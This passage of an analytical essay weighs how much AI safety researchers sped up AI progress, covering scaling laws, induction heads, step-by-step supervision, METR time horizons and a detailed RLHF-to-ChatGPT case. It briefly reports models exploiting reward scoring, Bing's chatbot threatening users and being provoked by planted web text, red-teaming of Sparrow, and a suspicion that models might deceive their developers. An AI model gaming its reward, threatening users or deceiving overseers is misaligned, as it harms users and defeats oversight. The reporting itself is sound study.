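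The safety community's share of the credit for the paper depends on whether credit is assigned by the authors' careers, their employer or the paper's content. Five of the ten authors went on to write Anthropic's first paper, and a sixth, Jeffrey Wu, also had links to safety work. If those careers are a fair guide to motive, the community supplied 50 to 60 per cent of the authors. If credit is assigned by employer, it all goes to OpenAI. If it is assigned by content, the paper counts as capabilities work because it shows how to get the most performance out of a budget.

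Ngo originally used the paper as evidence about Amodei's character, contrasting him with researchers who had kept dangerous ideas to themselves. Amodei, he said, had been unwilling to hold back even this one. A commenter replied that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo explained that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's wishes from his position as team leader and senior author. The author list, which shows who did the work, can't show who wanted to publish it. Ngo still found it odd that a paper would be published against its team leader's wishes, and suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei, but he withdrew the claim.

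### Interpretability and new designs

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. In 2022 Anthropic's interpretability team described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a text has already mentioned Harry Potter, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". The team argued that induction heads account for much of a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

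Other researchers soon used the finding. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, wanted an alternative to the transformer that needed less computation. They built a small test based on the behaviour of induction heads, found that existing alternatives did badly on it, and designed a new kind of layer, H3, that passed. A year later Dao and Albert Gu used a similar test on Mamba, another alternative. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, a commercial model that combines Mamba layers with transformer layers.

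These citations are substantive, because the designers used the finding to test their work. But the designs themselves came from separate research on a family of networks called state space models. Fu's group also used a second test, unrelated to Anthropic, of a model's ability to recall pairs of items, and they might well have found the same weakness with that test alone. It is harder to say whether interpretability has affected the design of the most capable models, since their developers keep the details secret.

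Anthropic's research on induction heads counts as safety work if judged by the researchers' motive and employer, but its content is basic science, and the people who used it to design better models were mostly outside the safety community. The TRACES researchers would have recorded Anthropic's paper as an early event in Jamba's history, while a Hindsight team comparing Jamba with an earlier model might have gone no further back than Mamba.

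The same thing could happen more often as interpretability improves. Sam Marks of Anthropic argues under *What just happened?* that practical applications are a good way to tell real interpretability findings from illusory ones. Product teams can use findings that pass this test.

### Step-by-step supervision

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through bad reasoning. One remedy is to have people check every step and train the model on their judgements, instead of checking only the answer. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, including Irving, compared the two approaches on school maths problems in 2022. Both produced about the same number of correct final answers, but feedback on the steps prevented more faulty reasoning.

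The following year Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried harder problems. They used 800,000 human judgements to train one model to score each step of a solution, then used it to choose the best of many attempts by another model. The chosen solutions were right 78 per cent of the time, clearly more often than when the scoring model had learned only from final answers. OpenAI presented scoring each step as good for safety as well as performance, because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the paper, were about to lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent AI.

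In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI listed Lightman and Sutskever among o1's foundational contributors. Some influence is likely because the same people worked on both projects, and the Hindsight teams found that ideas moved from research into weapons mostly through personal contact. But OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to show whether it rewarded individual steps.

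In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek provided something close to a test when it published its method for training R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics. At the central stage of training, the reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether it was in the required format. DeepSeek's researchers had also tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning, but they listed this among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scoring.

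Step-by-step supervision may therefore have helped OpenAI build the first reasoning model, but it isn't necessary for building one. An innovation count based on R1 would leave it out. The count would probably include chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning). That would be credited to Google, whose researchers published the best-known paper on it in 2022.

### Time horizons

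METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its time-horizon measurements in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

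An innovation count can't include this idea because no model contains it. If the idea has sped up AI, it has done so by changing investors' and developers' decisions. A former evaluator who built one of METR's test tasks argues on LessWrong that this has happened. The evaluator notes that two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's graph in January 2026 as the one exponential curve to bet on, and thinks other investors probably followed.

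The evaluator compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Carver Mead, the engineer who named Moore's law, said in a 1992 talk that it was really about human activity and what people are allowed to believe. Gordon Moore called it a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy in 2000. Chip companies believed their competitors would keep to the curve, so they all invested enough to do the same. The evaluator suspects that AI labs now treat the time horizon the same way. The evaluator is criticizing only this measurement, and admires most of METR's other work.

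In a reply, another LessWrong user notes that METR published the graph after most of the models on it had come out. The graph therefore can't have caused the trend from 2019 to early 2025. A faster trend since then would be weak evidence of an effect, because reasoning models were spreading over the same period. An investment memo or a lab's internal plan that set a time horizon as a target would be stronger evidence. The evaluator doesn't offer one, so although the link from METR to investors' arguments is well supported, it is still a guess that those arguments led to faster progress.

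The measurement counts as the safety community's work whether we classify it by motive or by employer. Its content is neither safety nor capabilities work, because the same graph can help a government prepare and an investor choose investments.

### Why the content of an idea does not settle the matter

Marks thinks it is "basically inevitable" that progress on alignment will speed up the sale of AI systems, and therefore their development, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He expects research on deeper alignment problems to improve today's products too. He also thinks researchers who try to avoid any question about capabilities do worse science, because studying either subject keeps raising questions about the other.

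Ngo agrees that alignment research can no longer be clearly separated from capabilities research. He tried for some time to rescue the distinction and gave up while writing *What just happened?*. Marks concludes that speeding up capabilities is far from enough to condemn alignment work, since good alignment work would do that anyway. Ngo worries instead that a label with no clear meaning lets people justify almost any project.

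*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of AI benchmarks, measured part of the overlap by checking whether models that were more capable in general also scored better on safety tests. General capability and safety scores were highly correlated for about half of the tests, according to a contributor to the study who commented under Ngo's essay. *Safetywashing* recommends that researchers report this correlation for their own benchmarks instead of arguing that the work is about safety.

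This helps to classify a test but is less informative about the research behind it. A high correlation could mean that work aimed at the test also makes models more capable, or only that more capable models score higher on it. The measure could not be applied to induction heads, which are a discovery rather than a test score.

It is better to record an idea's origin and its use separately. The safety community's input share of ideas is then the fraction of ideas in a system that came from people with a safety motive, regardless of the original paper's content. Induction heads would count towards the community's share of Jamba. If credit for the scaling laws is split equally among authors, at least half of it would count towards the community's share of GPT-3.

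Dividing up the value of the finished system is much harder. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering hoped to calculate the return on each piece of research but failed, partly because a better weapon usually depended on many advances that worked only in combination. GPT-3 likewise needed the transformer, the scaling laws and a supercomputer.

### Ideas that researchers kept to themselves

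All of these methods miss ideas that nobody published. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, decided to keep its research private by default because that research might help advance capabilities. Ngo reports that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies language models, knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became widespread. Ngo understands that Janus did not publicise it for the same reason. A commenter says they pressed EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, to keep quiet about the technique.

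The Prague researcher who complained that nobody gets credit for withholding ideas gave examples from a retreat in early 2023. The group there discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think on, building better software around them, and fixing the weaknesses that made them poor agents. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to its theoretical work.

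Holding back these ideas probably did little to delay AI progress. Google's researchers published chain-of-thought prompting anyway, and within months of the Prague retreat hobbyists were releasing programs that let GPT-4 work as an agent. The commenter who had lobbied EleutherAI isn't sure the lobbying made any difference and might not do it again. But if an idea would have turned up elsewhere within a year, publishing it brings progress forward by a year at most, so anyone who argues that silence achieved little should accept the same limit on the harm done by publishing similar ideas.

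Commercial secrecy leaves the same gap in the record. Marks says he publishes less than he used to because some of his work is routine and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Other work makes models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab is hiding an idea for safety or to keep it from competitors.

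One of Ngo's readers suggested that researchers keep a record by writing down a capabilities idea and publishing only its hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the idea, but once someone else has published the idea, the researcher can release the original text and anyone can check that it produces the same hash. Another reader had considered this but decided against it, because proving that an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A third thought that having an idea is much easier than making it work. Without dated records, historians have to rely on what researchers remember holding back, and researchers are more likely to remember the ideas that later proved right.

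## A worked case: human feedback and ChatGPT

RLHF is better documented than most ideas because its developers published at nearly every step. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users two months later. Nobody disputes that safety researchers did much of the work on RLHF, but people disagree about how much it contributed to ChatGPT's success and whether someone else would soon have developed it if they hadn't.

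### How RLHF works

Immediately after training on web text, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which often isn't what the user wants. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories. Given the same request, InstructGPT, their version of GPT-3 tuned with RLHF, began telling the story.

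RLHF starts with comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Researchers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit the rule

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, a person should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People have to judge only a sample of the answers, because the reward model scores the rest.

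The reward model makes mistakes, and a main model that trains against it for long enough can learn to exploit them. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the main model drifts away from its starting point:

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*p* / *p*₀).

Here *p* is the probability that the model now gives its answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

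### From video clips to summaries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was the first large demonstration of training AI with human feedback, and it used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of a robot or game, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. The researchers wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, and they connected this problem to concerns about misaligned AI.

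All six authors have documented links to safety work. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, Shane Legg had founded DeepMind's safety team, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic worked on it, and Tom Brown later went to Anthropic. But learning from human comparisons predates their paper. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of such research going back to 2011, and write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Akrour and colleagues. The scoring rule comes from a 1952 statistical model. Christiano's team made the method work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

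Christiano gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay from early 2023. He recalls that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't always evaluate the consequences of what an AI does. He wanted a working version so researchers could study those failures and build something better. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people.

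Christiano also tried the method on a language model in 2017, with help from Alec Radford, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined that year with more confidence in language models, built a larger team, and had a first result in 2019. In that work, the labellers and the researchers had different ideas of quality, and the model learned to copy out passages that the labellers liked. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem.

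For the new attempt, Christiano's team trained its labellers closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the advantage of human feedback over imitation came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap for a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

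Stiennon and colleagues write that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated the work "in part". Christiano led both this project and the 2017 one, and has described how the earlier project led to the later one, which is about as strong as evidence for such a link gets.

### InstructGPT, WebGPT and ChatGPT

Christiano thought the summarisation method looked ready for real products. Some of his team began applying it to the models OpenAI sold, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over his team.

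Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a project of OpenAI's alignment team and write that their method follows the earlier work on summarisation. Four of their paper's 20 authors were also among the nine who wrote the summarisation paper, so this link is strong too. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked answers from the model, and the team used the rankings for RLHF.

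The team's stated motive was alignment. They considered RLHF a building block for methods that might one day align superhuman systems, and valued the experience of testing it on real customers. They also made a commercial case for it. The final training of the largest model took 60 units of computing power, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a more cost-effective investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted. RLHF was therefore a capabilities technique as well as a safety technique.

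Meanwhile, John Schulman, Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and Suchir Balaji were jointly leading work on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and quote its sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained it on about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with a browser and about 21,500 comparisons between answers. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls Schulman justifying the project as alignment work by arguing, roughly, that a model able to look things up would be more honest. That argument was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment.

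The acknowledgements are stronger evidence. Nakano and colleagues thank Christiano and Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting that they work on factual errors. They wrote this before the argument about who was responsible for ChatGPT, so they had no stake in it.

The last link, to ChatGPT, is the least well documented, although both sides accept that OpenAI trained it with RLHF. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around then described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF, and the team dropped the browser, which was unreliable. This description comes from one unnamed person, and Ngo passed it on some years later. He was at OpenAI but, as far as his essay shows, didn't work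 on ChatGPT. The description is plausible because Schulman led both the WebGPT and ChatGPT teams.

### Sparrow and Anthropic's assistants

By the time ChatGPT came out, DeepMind and Anthropic had also trained assistants with RLHF, and both efforts involved people who had worked on the method at OpenAI.

At DeepMind, Irving led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow two months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers gave it 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to have a body, and paid people to try to trick it into breaking a particular rule. Sparrow broke that rule in 8 per cent of those conversations. The researchers hoped later versions could use debate, Irving's proposal that AI systems argue both sides of a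 question to help a human judge.

Anthropic proposed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then used RLHF to train one in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updating the models about once a week with new feedback. Amanda Askell is an author of both this paper and the InstructGPT paper. She did the InstructGPT work before leaving OpenAI.

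The labs soon borrowed ideas from one another. OpenAI's InstructGPT team took its definition of an aligned model from Anthropic's first paper, and DeepMind adapted the same definition for Sparrow. Their results differed somewhat. InstructGPT lost some ability on standard language tests, so the team had to mix in more ordinary training to limit the loss. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their alignment training improved performance on almost all such tests.

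These parallel projects make it less likely that RLHF was one lab's lucky discovery, but they are weak evidence that the rest of the field was about to adopt it. Glaese and colleagues compare Sparrow with LaMDA, SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3, chatbots from Google and Meta, and note that none of them used reinforcement learning. Five years after the 2017 paper, its authors and their current and former colleagues still ran most of the large RLHF projects.

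### The case for and against RLHF

Christiano argues that RLHF wasn't very important to the commercial value of AI in early 2023. He thought imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was nearly the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it.

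Christiano offered other explanations. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to talk with ordinary users, whereas its earlier models mostly served software developers, and had made it very easy to try. People also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought training on good example dialogues, with no reinforcement learning, would have had much the same effect, and that the public would have noticed the improvement by the time GPT-4 arrived anyway.

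Habryka's "only difference" is too strong. The underlying model had improved considerably between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, as Christiano pointed out, and ChatGPT was free and had a simple chat window. But these differences don't prove Christiano's claim about supervised training. Habryka thought good example dialogues would be much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave finer control over what a chatbot would say, including on controversial subjects that had embarrassed the makers of earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that examples give finer control, and that OpenAI had probably used them as well.

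#### Two versions of one model

OpenAI sold text-davinci-002, which it had trained without a reward model in the loop. A few days before releasing ChatGPT, it began selling text-davinci-003, which it had trained with full RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons of the two models that showed real but modest differences.

Comparing 002 with 003 is the closest thing to a natural experiment, but it has problems. To make 002, OpenAI had people rate its models' answers and trained the model to imitate the best ones. So 002 also learned from human feedback, and some commenters argued that its training was itself a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore measures the value of one way of using human judgements over another, and can't show what a model would be like without human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed the training data or the underlying model between the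 two.

The comparisons may also have measured the wrong thing. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that average scores on benign tasks reveal little about how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. A company deciding whether to release a product worries a lot about its worst answers. Another commenter had run small Turing tests on 002, found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. A third found ChatGPT about as good as 003, but more annoying and with a worse interface. These are single users' impressions, but the complaint about the interface fits badly with the idea that the chat window fully explains ChatGPT's success.

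#### The small model and the large one

The best-known result in favour of RLHF is that labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ngo cites this result against Christiano in *What just happened?* but mistakenly says the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues did fine-tune a 175-billion-parameter model on examples, but they used it as a baseline, measuring how often labellers preferred each of the other models to it.

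The correction matters because Christiano said that supervised training would have produced a good chatbot, not that plain GPT-3 would have been one. A better test of his claim compares two models of the same size, one with supervised training only and the other with RLHF as well. Labellers preferred the RLHF model about 73 per cent of the time.

The scoring rule for reward models can be used to divide the improvement roughly between RLHF and imitation of good examples. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, a lead of 1.73 points. They preferred it to the supervised model 73 per cent of the time, a lead of 1.02 points. If such points add up, RLHF supplied nearly 60 per cent of the improvement over plain GPT-3, and imitation supplied the rest. The points only approximately add up, and the error margins on the two preferences would allow RLHF's share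 to be anything from just under half to about three quarters.

Barnes has objected that InstructGPT probably overfitted to its labellers. RLHF trained it to produce what a group of contractors liked, and much the same group then judged the result. The supervised model had learned from the contractors' examples but had not been trained on their preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues had tried to check for this by hiring separate labellers who had no part in the training. These new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices also predicted other labellers' choices almost as well, with 69.6 per cent accuracy compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers they were trained on. This answers the narrow version of the objection, that the model had learned the quirks of particular people. But the new labellers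 came from the same agencies as the original ones, and paid contractors comparing answers side by side may want different things from a student using a chatbot to finish an essay.

WebGPT reports weaker results for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the version trained with it to the one that only imitated people 58 per cent of the time. A simpler method, in which the imitation model wrote 64 answers and the reward model chose the best, did better. Labellers preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same model 68 per cent of the time, and adding reinforcement learning to this method brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues also report that carefully tuning the imitation model closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning, so comparing RLHF with a hastily built alternative can overstate its benefit.

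These results support part of each man's case. Human judgements helped a great deal, as Habryka would expect, but much of the benefit didn't depend on reinforcement learning. However, choosing the best of 64 answers would have been expensive for a free service with millions of users, because the model has to write all 64 every time. Reinforcement learning adds to the cost only during training.

#### Bing

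In February 2023 Microsoft gave early users a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. It was soon insulting and threatening people, sometimes under the name Sydney. Habryka saw this as the missing experiment. He argued that if Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, then that method did not produce a product anyone could sell.

The "if" is a serious weakness. Habryka relied on Gwern's guesses about how Microsoft had trained the model, and said so. Ngo, writing in 2026, states as a fact that Bing's chatbot had no RLHF, but gives no source. Christiano accepted Gwern's account but thought Microsoft had trained the model badly, because it repeated itself in a way that 002 and LaMDA did not, even though they were trained without RLHF. Bing also read web pages during conversations, and some users were planting text on the web to provoke it.

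Habryka offered to bet that the chatbot would still go wrong far more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone. One commenter suggested a middle position, that RLHF does little for a model's good answers but is better at preventing bad ones. That would explain why Christiano saw modest differences in ordinary use and Habryka saw a large one in public. It also fits the results from Sparrow, where both supervised training and reinforcement learning reduced rule-breaking, and reinforcement learning combined with choosing among several answers worked best. But the model broke the rules more often when DeepMind rewarded it only for pleasing people, so RLHF prevents bad answers only if the people giving feedback look for them.

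#### Hassabis on Sparrow

Demis Hassabis expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". *What just happened?* quotes him as saying in retrospect, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His opinion deserves some weight because he ran the lab, co-wrote the paper and had changed his mind.

But Hassabis was comparing RLHF with the "raw networks", which he said were not very compelling to talk to. Christiano would agree about those, but the alternative he had in mind was a model trained on thousands of good dialogues, which Hassabis's remark doesn't cover.

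The evidence suggests that Christiano underrated RLHF. The 73 per cent preference is the best measurement available, and it contradicts the claim that imitation was nearly as good. But ChatGPT might still have succeeded without RLHF, because many of its first users had never tried a language model and would have had nothing to compare a supervised version with.

### Whether Schulman's team would have built it anyway

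Christiano thinks somebody would certainly have used RLHF before long. He credits ChatGPT to Schulman's team. He describes Schulman as a reinforcement learning specialist who liked to make useful things and had moved to language models because of GPT-3's success. He argues that such a person would obviously have built ChatGPT or something just as good. Schulman was also the lead inventor of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used.

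Habryka was unimpressed, because Schulman cared about safety too. He guessed that Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka would have been more persuaded by RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. Neither Sparrow nor Anthropic's assistant came from such a company. Before 2020, researchers elsewhere had also used human feedback to train systems for dialogue, translation and summarisation. At least one of these projects, by Böhm and colleagues in 2019, was much smaller than OpenAI's, with only about 2,500 rated summaries to learn from.

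The acknowledgements in the WebGPT paper complicate Christiano's argument. If ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, and Christiano and Barnes suggested WebGPT, then safety researchers helped Schulman's team choose the project that led to ChatGPT. Schulman would probably have arrived at a chatbot by another route, given his skills and the model he had, but the delay could have been months or longer. Habryka said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else making such a chatbot. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

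Christiano conceded that the more advanced methods he had hoped to build on RLHF mostly didn't work on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work at a smaller scale. He also thought the stronger complaint against safety researchers was that they had helped train large language models.

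Whether Schulman counts as part of the safety community is a separate question from whether he would have done the work anyway. In 2016 he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei, Christiano and others, and by Ngo's account he gave a safety reason for WebGPT while working on it. That is enough to include him under a rule that counts anyone who acted partly to make AI safer. But most of his research before ChatGPT was on reinforcement learning in general, he took charge of alignment research only in 2024, and nothing public shows what he thought the purpose of ChatGPT was. He therefore belongs in a high estimate of the community's share but not in a low one. PPO belongs in neither, because he and his co-authors developed it as a general-purpose algorithm.

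### How later training changed

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic published a method that needed fewer human judgements. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an AI model guided by written principles replaces people in judging which answers are harmful. The reward model and the reinforcement learning stay the same, so the method is a direct extension of RLHF. Christiano says he and his colleagues had discussed something similar years earlier, using a model's predictions of what people would prefer instead of new human labels.

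Anthropic later had models write tests for other models and probe them for faults. *What just happened?* describes this as a steady handover of checking from humans to AI. Ngo suspects that by 2026 the company relied so heavily on AI help that it could no longer reliably tell whether its models were deceiving it.

Developers can train reasoning models without human comparisons or a reward model when a program can check the final answer, as DeepSeek did with R1. This method owes more to ordinary reinforcement learning than to Christiano's work. Developers still need some kind of judge for essays, advice and other work that a program can't check.

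By 2026, RLHF in its original form was one of several methods developers used after a model's first stage of training. Someone counting the ideas in a 2026 reasoning model would give RLHF less weight than they would for ChatGPT, and would have to decide whether AI feedback is a new idea or a cheaper version of RLHF.

### The range for ChatGPT

The table lists seven main ingredients of ChatGPT and the safety community's share of the credit for each, on a scale from none to all. The low column includes only credit that is hard to deny, and the high column includes all the credit that could reasonably be given.

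| Ingredient | Who supplied it | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on general text before any special task | Radford and colleagues at OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very large scale | Amodei's teams, with earlier work at Baidu | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PPO | Schulman and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised training on instructions | OpenAI's alignment team, with parallel work elsewhere | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
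| Reward model from human comparisons | Christiano and colleagues, with earlier academic work | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chat format and free public release | Schulman's team and OpenAI's leaders | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Share of the seven** | | **7%** | **29%** | **57%** |

Someone else could split the list differently. Dividing the transformer into its parts would lower all the figures, and leaving out whatever GPT-3 already had would raise them. The fifth row also shows why the community's share depends less on the argument between Christiano and Habryka than one might expect. If Christiano is right that supervised training would have done almost as well, some of the credit moves from RLHF to supervised training, which OpenAI's alignment team also did. Supervised training was easier to replace, though, because Google and others were already training models on instructions.

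Weighting by importance gives a similar spread. Habryka estimates that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so if the community gets full credit for RLHF, its share is at least 50 per cent. Christiano gives no percentage, but if "very similar" without RLHF means a loss of 5 per cent, RLHF's share is 5 per cent. The InstructGPT measurements suggest a share in between. Suppose that tuning of every kind supplied between a quarter and a half of ChatGPT's advance over GPT-3, and the rest came from the stronger underlying model and the free chat window. If RLHF was responsible for nearly 60 per cent of what tuning achieved, its share of the advance was between 15 and 29 per cent.

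## From a share of inputs to an effect on progress

If the safety community supplied 5 per cent of AI's researchers, their absence could have slowed AI progress by more or less than 5 per cent. The slowdown depends on how much each of them added compared with other researchers, and on how a field's pace changes when it gains or loses people. Paul Christiano has argued since 2021 that the slowdown would be small.

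### Christiano's argument

In *AMA*, a question session on the Alignment Forum in spring 2021, Christiano was asked to imagine a future in which his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain what had happened. He listed five possibilities in roughly descending order of plausibility. The last was that alignment work had hastened dangerous AI, either because nobody could build influential systems without it or because it gave developers more to gain from AI.

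He worried little about this. Even if he worked full-time on advancing AI, which he wasn't trying to do, he would be a small part of that effort. He was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI arrived sooner.

His 2023 essay on RLHF extended the argument to safety research in general. Its premises were that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, that they aren't focused on speeding it up, and that the field has diminishing returns to simultaneous effort, so each extra person working at the same time adds less than the one before. He concluded that people should expect safety research to make up a small part of capabilities progress. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this, but thought most critics hadn't looked at the details realistically.

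His comparison with safety work is easier to judge in days. Suppose 300 people do safety research and are all equally productive. One person then does in a year what the whole field does in 1.2 days. If that person's work brings advanced AI forward by less than 1.2 days, more safety research gets done before advanced AI arrives than if they had not done the work. In a field of 100 people, the threshold is 3.7 days. The argument therefore holds only if each person's effect on AI progress is tiny in absolute terms, and even a week per person per year would be too much.

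### A small fraction of the people

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives rough numbers for the first premise. In 2023 the world had about 300 alignment researchers and plausibly 100,000 capabilities researchers, 30,000 of whom had attended the same conference. Alignment researchers were about 0.3 per cent of the two groups combined.

A critic of Christiano's essay objected that most of those 100,000 people care little about AGI and work on local problems, and that capabilities progress is far easier than alignment progress. Christiano answered that this doesn't change safety researchers' share, because if capabilities work is easy for them, it is easy for everyone else too. The critic also believed that GPT had begun as an alignment strategy, but after Christiano denied this, the critic looked into it and agreed with him.

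The first objection is stronger, and Christiano's own figures support it. In a footnote added to the essay long afterwards, he made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

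These guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. But in a field of 100,000, the average researcher's share is 0.001 per cent, so Christiano's guess for his own share is about 300 times the average. The field was smaller then, but even if it had only 20,000 people, his share would have been 60 times the average.

So we can learn little from the first premise about the people whose influence is in dispute. It may still be true of the typical safety researcher, who has never worked on a large language model at a leading lab.

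### Whether being right about AI multiplies a person's effect

A participant in the 2021 session made a similar point with a different argument. If people who worry about AI are broadly correct, they are right about some important things that the rest of the field gets surprisingly wrong, so they might contribute as much as a much larger fraction of the field. The participant thought Christiano's overall point still stood, but that Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other researchers.

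Ngo makes a much stronger claim in the discussion under *What just happened?*. He writes that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can produce "orders of magnitude more capabilities progress" than equally clever mainstream researchers, even without aiming for it. He attributes this to local incentives, which steer almost all capabilities researchers and keep them from seriously considering unconventional strategies.

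Ngo's best example is the belief in scale. He remembers Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, based on intuitions much like Dario Amodei's. As far as Ngo could tell, almost nobody else at DeepMind except Shane Legg sympathised. Ngo notes that Leike and Amodei were too optimistic about the date, since both expected AGI to exist by now. But they were right that progress would be much faster than most researchers thought, and Amodei was in a position to act on that belief.

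Amodei's position mattered as well as his foresight. Eliezer Yudkowsky took AGI seriously long before Amodei did, but his institute never trained a leading model. Amodei had OpenAI's money and a supercomputer from Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever also believed in scale, though he led no safety team at the time. Looking only at people whose bets paid off also makes it easy to overrate foresight.

Ngo's "orders of magnitude" could be true of a few people, but not of the community on average. If each of the 300 alignment researchers had done as much as 1,000 others, together they would have done three quarters of the field's work.

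### Whether safety researchers were trying to speed AI up

The second premise is true of only some safety researchers. MIRI withheld research because it might advance capabilities. Amodei argued for making models larger as fast as possible, and his reasons don't change how fast the models grew.

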